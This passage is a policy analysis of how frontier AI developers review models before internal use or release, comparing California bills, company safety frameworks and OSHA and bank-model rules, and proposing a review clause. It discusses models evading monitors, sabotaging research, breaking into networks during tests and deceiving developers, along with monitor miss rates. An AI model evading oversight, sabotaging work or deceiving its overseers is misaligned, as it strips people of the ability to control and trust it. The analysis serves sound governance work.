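The next Congress begins on January 3, and any federal bill that has not passed by then will have to be reintroduced. California's session starts in earnest on January 4, as White reports in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*. Moses points out that the state's bills usually take effect the following January, which would mean 2028. An earlier start generally requires an urgency clause and a two-thirds vote in each chamber, which is 27 votes in the Senate. SB 813 first passed there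 with 31 votes and SB 53 with 37, according to the Assembly committee's analyses, though only 29 senators voted for SB 53's final version. Neither of those laws limited research, so SB 27 may not get the same majority.

### One model under three sets of rules

The company in the March example trained its model with more than 10²⁶ operations and has enough revenue for SB 53 to apply. In early March, the company assesses the model and finds that it could probably break into a hospital's network, and that the company's monitoring might not detect it. The company plans to open the model to most of its staff on March 10 and release it on July 1.

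| Decision or event | SB 53 | AB 1, if enacted | MONITOR Act, if enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff use, March 10 | The company reviews the finding as its framework describes, then decides | The law requires the assessment and a response to the danger; a state-assigned evaluator may object | No approval needed |
| Deception discovered, April 20 | Report by May 5 if it meets a narrow definition | Report by April 21; the state may suspend use | Release is still awaiting approval |
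| Release, July 1 | The company reviews again, publishes a report and decides | The company assesses again and decides, unless the state orders otherwise | The government decides |

SB 53 would allow staff to start using the model despite the finding, as long as the company's framework did not forbid it. This would be harder to justify under AB 1 and harder to hide with the evaluator present. Only the MONITOR Act would let the government refuse the release on July 1, but by then most of the staff would have been using the model for 113 days.

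AB 1 is therefore stronger at the first decision, and the MONITOR Act is stronger at the last. The two bills could work together, with the federal regulator relying on what evaluators had seen during internal use.

### Delay and the supply of evaluators

Approval would delay useful models as well as dangerous ones. A model that finds software flaws is most useful to defenders in the weeks before attackers get something similar. The length of the delay would depend on the regulator's staffing. If five companies each submit a model every six weeks and each examination takes four weeks, the regulator will have three or four models under examination at any time, or ten if each examination takes twelve weeks.

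Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has accepted this kind of delay. In a June essay that the Assembly committee quotes, he compared frontier models to aircraft and argued that the government should block or reverse the release of any that fail high safety standards. The comparison supports inspection before use, but a model may be out of date in months, while an aircraft design stays in service for decades. Embedded evaluators would partly solve this problem because they can start work while a model is still in training. A regulator could also approve a model for vetted defenders first, much as Anthropic did on its own in April. For internal use, the delay would depend mostly on whether AB 1 required a new assessment for every modified version of a model, which would leave engineers waiting much of the time.

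The shortage of evaluators will be harder to fix. California's criteria for verification organizations are not due until May 2027. *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (Johnson, 2026) reported in October that lawmakers were still learning about the pitfalls. The few organizations with the necessary skills, such as METR, already work with the companies they would inspect. Anthropic's proposal would require evaluators to have no financial interest in the developer, a good rule that would shrink the supply further.

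Supporters can reply that only a few companies spend enough to qualify, so the state would need several good teams rather than a whole profession. That is convincing for the first year or two. But the companies under inspection can pay experts far more than a state can.

Some supporters of regulation worry instead that new duties will take effect too late. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, an advocacy group that sponsors both California bills, wrote that full recursive self-improvement could begin in 2027. If he is right, an ordinary effective date of January 2028 would be too late to cover the model that mattered most. This is a reason to pass the simplest duties first, such as assessment before internal use and faster incident reports, and to leave those that need new institutions for later.

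### Secrecy, capture and the limits of a state

Embedded evaluators would learn things that a competitor or a foreign government would pay for, and each person given access adds to the risk of a leak. Anthropic's proposal would forbid evaluators from copying, keeping or disclosing confidential details such as a model's architecture, cost or size, but would otherwise leave them generally free to publish, including their concerns about the company. This is a better balance than letting the company approve the final text, which Anthropic's arrangements with METR have partly allowed. People could still dispute what is confidential, and the state would need someone other than the company to settle those disputes.

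Critics of AI regulation often argue that large companies welcome it because smaller rivals cannot afford to comply. Mowshowitz replies that these bills restrict only frontier laboratories, so they would put OpenAI, Anthropic and Google at a disadvantage. His reply is convincing for SB 27, which has a $1 billion threshold, but less so for AB 1, which would cover companies that SB 53 does not. Still, a company that spends $100 million a year on research can afford an assessment.

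The other danger is that evaluators who spend years inside a company befriend its staff, come to share its assumptions, or hope to work there. State assignment prevents the company from dismissing them, but it does not address this danger. California could rotate evaluators between companies and restrict them from joining a company they had inspected. However, newly rotated evaluators would not know which of a company's many internal tools matter.

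Opponents can also question whether one state should set the pace of AI research for the whole country. This objection is serious for SB 27 because much of the computing power it would limit may be outside California, and a company could move research staff as well. AB 1 is easier to defend because requiring an assessment of what a model might do to people, and requiring the company to address the findings, is close to a state's ordinary work of protecting public safety. Newsom justifies state action by pointing to Congress's failure to act, and in his executive order he describes California's measures as necessary "absent federal action".

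That justification would weaken if Congress passed a strong law, and the federal government may go to court before Congress acts. Moses notes that a Justice Department task force is already targeting California's AI laws. Attorney General Rob Bonta, who sponsors AB 1 and SB 27, would have to defend them in court.

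## What a review procedure must contain

A complete review procedure has seven elements: a trigger, evidence about the model, a test of adequacy, a decision-maker, a set of possible outcomes, a record, and a rule for repeating the review. No frontier AI law now in force settles all seven. Regulators of chemical plants and banks faced many of the same questions decades earlier, and some of their answers also apply to frontier AI.

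### Chemical plants and bank models

The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) has required pre-startup safety reviews at chemical plants since 1992. The rule, 29 CFR 1910.119(i), applies to processes that hold more than set quantities of dangerous chemicals. A company must review every new facility and any modified facility whose changes are significant enough to alter the plant's written safety information.

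Before any hazardous chemical enters the process, the review must confirm that the equipment matches its design, that safety and emergency procedures "are in place and are adequate", and that the operators have finished their training. At a new facility, the company must also have analyzed the hazards and dealt with the resulting recommendations. The OSHA rule does not require the agency's approval or an outside reviewer.

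OSHA's rule does not define "adequate" either. Reviewers can still apply the word because engineers have detailed codes for equipment such as pressure vessels and relief valves, and another part of the rule requires companies to follow good engineering practice. Frontier AI has few such codes, but SB 53 allows for future ones by requiring each framework to describe how the developer incorporates national standards, international standards and the industry's agreed best practices. If a standards body published a method for testing the monitoring of internal agents, California developers would have to explain how they had dealt with it.

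OSHA's requirement to deal with recommendations before startup would transfer well to AI models. In Anthropic's 24-hour check of Mythos Preview, the team found that the model was better than its predecessor at evading a monitor, and recommended going ahead. A rule like OSHA's would have required the company to show what it had done about each such finding before it went ahead.

The trigger transfers less well to AI, because chemicals enter a plant on a particular day, while access to a model expands gradually from a few testers to the whole staff. An inspector can also examine an empty plant safely, but testers have to run a model to learn what it does. The Hugging Face break-in happened during tests, so an AI rule has to cover dangerous tests as well as ordinary use.

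Banks offer a better example of how to challenge a conclusion. In 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued guidance on the statistical models that banks use, for instance, to predict which borrowers will default. Its central idea was "effective challenge", meaning criticism by objective, informed people who can get a model changed. According to the guidance, effective challenge depends on the critics' incentives, competence and influence. Banks were generally to have models validated by people who had neither built nor used them. They were also to keep an inventory of their models and check at least once a year whether each validation still held.

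Much of the guidance relied on comparing predictions with results, which frontier developers often can't do. If a bank's model predicts that 2% of 50,000 borrowers will default, the bank expects 1,000 defaults, so 1,300 would show that the prediction was wrong. A developer that puts the yearly chance of a catastrophe at one in 10,000 will probably see no catastrophe even if the true chance is ten times higher. It has to learn from near misses instead, such as actions that monitoring blocked or should have blocked.

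Bank examiners also visit banks, read the validation files and press for changes, which gave the guidance much of its force. California has no comparable inspectors, although AB 1's embedded evaluators would be nearly equivalent.

### What companies promise about internal use

Most published company policies concentrate on release. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares twelve companies' policies on nine elements, which do not include a review before internal use. All twelve policies included some form of accountability, nine gave conditions for halting deployment, and eight gave them for halting development.

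Some of these entries are now out of date. The survey used an Anthropic policy that the company has since replaced with one that drops its general commitment to pause. It also predates Google DeepMind's current policy. OpenAI's 2025 framework is still in effect, but the company was preparing a new version in August, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

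| Company | Internal use that calls for a decision | Who decides | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | "Relevant" deployments, which may include internal ones | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Executives weigh risks against benefits |
| OpenAI | Use of agents that are a substantial advance in capability | Chief executive or a designee, with advice from a safety group | Safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk |
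| Google DeepMind | High-risk uses of a model that has reached certain levels of ability | The "appropriate governance function" | The added likelihood of harm is acceptable |

In February 2025, Google DeepMind announced a policy requiring a governance body to approve a safety case before a model with critical capabilities became generally available (Google DeepMind, 2025). In September, it extended these reviews to "large-scale internal deployments" of models with advanced AI research abilities (Google DeepMind, 2025).

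The current version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) selects internal deployments for review by purpose, no longer by scale. It covers "high-risk internal deployments", meaning staff uses that could enable severe harm, such as building the company's security infrastructure or automating AI research. Ten engineers doing such work can therefore trigger a review, but using the model to summarize meetings may not, even across ten thousand employees.

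The model must also have reached one of three levels of ability:

- **Stealth and situational awareness:** the model understands its surroundings and can evade basic oversight well enough that Google cannot rule out its significantly undermining human control.
- **Research acceleration:** the model "has been used to accelerate AI development", and AI progress has become substantially faster than in the past.
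- **Research automation:** the model can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at roughly the same cost.

For such a model, Google develops safeguards, tests them against the model and people who might misuse it, and assesses the remaining risk. At the two research levels, it also writes a safety case. High-risk use can begin only after the governance function accepts the remaining risk. At the stealth level, Google can also accept the risk on the grounds that the model is very unlikely to have harmful inclinations. Those grounds would be weak if the model can tell when it is being tested.

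The procedure is different for models that could help people carry out cyberattacks, build weapons or manipulate others. Google must protect the weights of these models, but it doesn't have to review other safeguards before staff use the models. It considers background checks and access restrictions enough protection against employees who might misuse them.

OpenAI's rules are almost the reverse of Google's, since only a High rating in cybersecurity triggers safeguards against misalignment. A model that excels at hacking but not at research could therefore need more internal safeguards at OpenAI than at Google, while a model with the opposite strengths could need more at Google. Each company has a plausible theory of where the danger lies, but a law that covers both should not depend on either.

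Google's procedure also has a timing problem. A model reaches the acceleration level only after people have used it to speed up research, so a review triggered by this level cannot come before that use. The stealth level may trigger a review earlier, but a model could be very useful for research without being good at evading oversight. Google also promises its full capability assessment only before a model's first external deployment. During development it runs shorter checks, which would have to detect a dangerous model before staff put it to high-risk use.

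Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) applies the framework to a model from October. It finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, although AI is automating some parts of the work with people still involved. This is useful evidence about what has already happened, but reviewers deciding on the next model also need a forecast.

### Trigger

The trigger determines whether a review happens, and SB 53's word "extensively" is too vague to serve as one. A law could define extensive use by the number of users, computing power, the model's access to sensitive systems, its autonomy, or its use in AI research. The thresholds below are illustrative.

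| Measure | Possible threshold | Use that it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 100 employees | Ten engineers running the model on the whole codebase |
| Computing power | 1% of the company's total in any week | One agent with administrator access |
| Sensitive access | Power to change security systems, model weights or training code | Thousands of staff relying on the model's advice |
| Autonomy | One hour of action without a person's approval | Staff who approve each step without reading it |
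| AI research | Any real experiment or training run | An agent that manages the company's network |

OpenAI relies partly on scale, and Google DeepMind on sensitive access and research. Anthropic's voluntary policy uses autonomy to determine which internal models a risk report must cover, and its 24-hour check restricted the model's access to tools that act on a computer. SB 27 would directly restrict use in AI research.

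Every measure of extensive use misses some cases, so the safest definition requires review when any one of them is met. Suppose the company in the March example gives its new model to forty engineers on February 20 and lets the model edit training code. If the definition counted only whether the model had a hundred users, no review would be required until March 10, when most of the staff got access. Counting sensitive access as well would move the deadline eighteen days earlier, so the company would have to complete the review before the engineers got the model.

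A definition this broad will cover some harmless uses. For example, one researcher running a small experiment with the model would meet the last test in the table. The law could therefore allow a short check for narrow uses and require a full review only for wider or riskier ones.

A review procedure needs a separate rule for tests, preferably one that exempts them only if someone has confirmed the containment and monitoring beforehand, with extra care when testers switch off the model's usual safeguards. Exempting all testing, as SB 1047 largely would have, would miss cases like the one involving Hugging Face. But if the law counted every test as use, a company would have to review the model before it could gather the evidence for the review.

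### Evidence about the version in use

A review is useful only if its evidence describes the model that people will use. Developers produce many versions of a model within weeks. Google DeepMind treats versions that come mainly from the same foundational training run as one model, though it tests new versions further. That is a sensible way to organize the work, but it means the model's name doesn't identify which version the evidence describes. Nearly all the significant incidents during Anthropic's internal use of Mythos Preview involved early versions, so a reviewer would have learned little about the risk at the time from a report on the final version.

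The record should identify each version by its weights, tools, permissions and safeguards together. Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for example, differ only in their safeguards, and an agent with access to a company's network is more dangerous than the same model in a chat window. Someone should also check that the safeguards are running, as Anthropic's lapse with its bioweapon filters showed.

A law can specify which version of a model the evidence must cover in three ways. It can require evidence about the model in general, which takes little work but lets a company approve one version and use another. It can require a full set of tests on the exact version the company will use, which would make engineers wait after every small change. Or it can accept tests of an earlier version if the company lists the differences and explains why they don't matter.

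If a company tests a version from March 1 and then gives staff a version with another week of training, the most practical option is to rerun the most important tests and explain why the remaining results still apply. A reviewer who isn't convinced could ask for more evidence.

The evidence should also include what went wrong in testing, such as refusals, missing data and tests the company planned but never ran. Only seven of the twelve policies in METR's survey promised to draw out a model's full capabilities, so a reviewer can't assume that the testers tried hard to do so. People who write a safety case for their own model also tend to notice evidence for their case more than evidence against it. Listing the case's assumptions separately makes it easier to challenge, and the Argon report includes such a list for the risk of losing control.

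### Test of adequacy

A company can judge its safeguards by a general standard, by comparison with other models or against a numerical limit. OpenAI's "sufficiently minimize" is a general standard, as was SB 1047's "unreasonable risk". Such wording adapts to new dangers but lets the company decide what the standard means after seeing the results. Google DeepMind's test, which requires the increase in the likelihood of harm to be at "an acceptable level", has the same weakness.

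For misuse, Google considers whether other public models have similar abilities and weaker safeguards, in which case releasing its own model may add little risk. This comparison makes some sense for a customer who could switch to a competitor, but little sense for an agent inside Google, because a competitor's public chatbot has no access to Google's training code.

METR's survey found that xAI and Magic, a company that builds coding models, relied heavily on quantitative benchmarks. Microsoft preferred qualitative thresholds because they leave more flexibility. Not every question can be settled with numbers, but where a company can measure a safeguard, a numerical limit set in advance is harder to reinterpret than a qualitative one. The procedure also needs a rule for handling uncertainty in the measurement.

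Suppose the main danger is that an internal agent sabotages other research, and the main safeguard is monitoring software. The company decides that the software may miss at most 20% of attempts. Testers stage 100 attempts, and the software misses 14. Because the test is small, the true miss rate is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 8% to 22%.

The model passes if the rule compares the measured rate of 14% with the 20% limit, but fails if the rule compares the upper end of the interval, 22%, with that limit. A company that writes only that "the miss rate must not exceed 20%" can choose between these rules after it knows the result.

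Software that truly misses 22% of attempts would pass a rule based on the measured rate more than a third of the time, by missing 20 or fewer in a test of 100. It would pass a rule based on the upper end less than 1% of the time.

The stricter rule allows at most eleven misses in 100 attempts, so software that truly misses 14% would fail about three times in four, even though that is well within the limit. With 400 attempts, the same software would pass almost nine times in ten. The stricter rule therefore gives a company with good safeguards a reason to test more. Under the looser rule, a company with poor safeguards is more likely to pass if it tests less.

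When a wrong approval could be catastrophic, the upper end is the better choice. In the example, the company should run more tests or, until it can, restrict the model.

The limit also needs a justification. If an agent makes ten independent attempts, the chance that at least one gets through is about 78% when the software misses 14% of attempts, and about 89% when it misses 20%. Either rate would be reasonable only if attempts were rare or other safeguards would catch most of what the software missed. The interval also accounts only for sampling error, so the true rate could lie well outside it if real sabotage looks different from the staged attempts.

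### Decision-maker and dissent

The company needs to name the person who decides, so that someone is responsible. A law could let the company choose that person, require a senior executive who does not run research or products, or give the decision to the board or the government. California leaves the choice open. The MONITOR Act would have the government decide whether a model can be released.

An executive outside research and products is probably the best person to make most internal decisions. A board meets too rarely to decide on every model, and a regulator would need staff who could respond within days. The board could still hear appeals and decide the most dangerous cases.

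The bank guidance provides a good standard for judging whether reviewers can do their job. By that standard, the Anthropic staff who ran the 24-hour check had plenty of competence but limited influence, because research leaders made the decision. The influence of OpenAI's safety group depends largely on the chief executive.

Google DeepMind's arrangement is hard to judge because its framework does not identify the governance function. In the framework's single paragraph on governance, the company promises legal, compliance and safety reviews, with procedures for escalating concerns. The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls this section thin and criticizes the framework's reliance on internal judgment.

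In August 2026, Google was moving its 90-person AI responsibility team from DeepMind to its global affairs division. According to Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*, the move raised fears that the team would lose access and independence. Distance from developers can help reviewers resist pressure, but reviewers who lose access to the models and the people building them also lose competence and influence. The framework does not indicate whether this team takes part in approvals.

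Outside review can supply some of the missing independence. In April, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews of risk reports and to approve the reviewers. This is better than letting executives choose their own reviewers, but the power covers periodic reports and does not guarantee a review before staff start using a model.

The procedure should also record disagreement. Each reviewer could write down a conclusion before hearing the others, and the decision-maker could then answer any objection in writing. Without these steps, a warning can get lost before it reaches the decision-maker, as one did at OpenAI before the Hugging Face break-in.

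The law would have to require companies to record dissent, because they may prefer not to write down objections that could be used against them. This requirement would also help people with weak legal protection, such as outside testers on contract. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, legislators removed contractors from SB 53's whistleblower protections, so these testers may have no safe way to object later.

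### Outcomes

If a review can end only in approval or refusal, there will be strong pressure to approve, because refusing could waste months of work. The decision-maker should have at least five choices: approve the use, approve it with conditions, limit it to certain people or tasks, postpone the decision until there is more evidence, or refuse.

Companies have already used most of these options. Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to selected partners and approved Fable 5 for general sale with extra safeguards. OpenAI delayed its largest planned training run after the Hugging Face break-in. In the monitoring example, the company could let researchers use the model for tasks that give it no access to training code or weights while testers stage another 300 attempts.

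Conditions attached to an approval are easy to forget once people start using a model. Each one needs a person responsible for it, a way to check it and an expiry date. If extra tests are due by April 10, for example, and nobody has finished them, permission should end that day unless the decision-maker renews it. A refusal should explain what evidence would change the decision, so engineers know what to fix.

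The law also has to attach consequences to a bad result. SB 53 leaves these to the company's framework, while the European code forbids a signatory from proceeding. An intermediate option is to let executives override a bad result only with the board's consent and written reasons. This is weaker than a ban but better suited to a test that will sometimes reject a safe model.

### Record

Without a record, nobody can later establish whether a review happened or what the decision-maker knew. The record should contain the date, the exact model version, the proposed use, the evidence, the adequacy test, the decision, any conditions and any dissent. The company should complete it before use begins, since people who write an account after an accident tend to make the decision look more careful than it was.

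Deciding who may read the record is harder. Keeping all of it inside the company protects secrets, but then outsiders can learn what is in it only through leaks. Publishing all of it could help thieves find weak points in the monitoring. Illinois and the EU compromise by giving auditors or a regulator access to most of the material.

Google DeepMind promises less, saying that it aims to inform the authorities if a model at a critical level poses an "unmitigated and material risk" to public safety. This promise no longer applies once the company decides that its safeguards are sufficient, so the government may never see those decisions, which are the ones that most need checking.

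A workable compromise would have three levels of disclosure. The company would keep the full record for five years and show it to auditors or state officials on request. Within a few days of each decision, it would send the state a short confidential notice stating the model version, the use, the outcome and any dissent. When it released the model, it would publish a summary that included the date extensive internal use began.

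Competitors may hurry if they learn of a powerful model, which is a good reason to keep the notice confidential at first. It is a weaker reason to hide the date after release, when the model is already public.

### Events that require a new review

An approval becomes less reliable as the model, its tools and its users change. Under OSHA's approach, which is useful here, a plant does not need a new safety review when it replaces a valve with one of the same specifications, but it usually does when it changes its process. Fixing a bug in a model's chat window is like replacing the valve, while training the model further or letting it run code on its own is like changing the process.

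METR's example framework lists events that should prompt at least a light test. They include each doubling of effective training compute (computing power adjusted for improvements in method), each round of later training, and the addition of new tools. The list is easy to apply because engineers know when these events happen.

Google DeepMind instead asks whether a new version is materially better and whether the improvement could undermine the reasons for accepting the risk. This avoids pointless reviews but requires more judgment. The company compares each version with the last one that had a full assessment, which matters because small improvements add up. If a model improves by 3% in each of twelve updates, it is about 43% better by the end, but a company that compared each update only with the previous one might never notice a material change.

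A company should also reconsider its decision after an incident. If it discovers on April 20 that its model has deceived it, it should not wait for the release review in July. It could suspend the uses most similar to the one that went wrong while reviewers check whether the other uses are still safe. Incidents at other companies can matter too, a point also made in the European code.

If each legal review expired after a set period, the next one would catch changes that nobody had noticed. Six months is a reasonable maximum for a model in extensive use, and a shorter period would suit one that does AI research. If little has changed, the new review can be brief.

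### An illustrative clause

A legislator could combine these choices in a clause like the one below. The numbers are placeholders, and a regulator should be able to adjust them.

A large frontier developer must complete a review before it releases a frontier model or begins extensive internal use. Internal use is extensive if more than 100 people can use the model, if it takes more than 1% of the developer's computing power in any week, if it can change security systems, training code or model weights, if it can act for more than an hour without a person's approval, or if it carries out AI research. Tests do not count if the developer has first confirmed that it can contain and monitor them. The evidence must cover the version that people will use, with its tools, permissions and safeguards, and the developer must explain any difference from the version it tested. The developer must set its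 limits before testing, and if it measures a risk, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval must be within the limit. A senior executive who does not run research or products must make the decision and answer every reviewer's objection in writing. The executive may approve the use, add conditions, restrict it, postpone it or refuse it. Only the board may override a refusal, and it must give written reasons. The developer must keep the full record for five years, notify the state in confidence within five days of the decision, and publish a summary at release. It must repeat the review after a material change or a serious incident, and at least every six months.

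The clause lets developers choose their own limits, so they could still set them too high. But they would have to do so before seeing the results, and auditors and state officials could read their reasons.

Existing rules contain some of these elements. New York and Illinois share California's wording on most of them.

| Element | California | New York and Illinois | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
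| Trigger | Release or "extensive" internal use, undefined | The same; New York's office could probably define it | Full assessment before release; lighter tests earlier |
| Evidence | Whatever the framework promises | The same, though New York requires more detail in the framework | Tests of the model, usually including outside tests |
| Adequacy | Undefined | Undefined | The company must find the risk acceptable, with a safety margin |
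| Decision-maker | The company chooses | The company chooses; Illinois auditors check whether senior staff have real authority | The company chooses; the code describes a separation of roles |
| Outcomes | No ban unless the framework contains one | The same | The company may not proceed if the risk is unacceptable |
| Record | No duty to record the review; confidential summaries of internal-use assessments | The same, plus a published audit report in Illinois | A full report to the AI Office by release, with short delays allowed |
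| New review | At the next decision to release or use extensively | The same | After material changes or serious incidents; usually every six months for the most capable models on the market |
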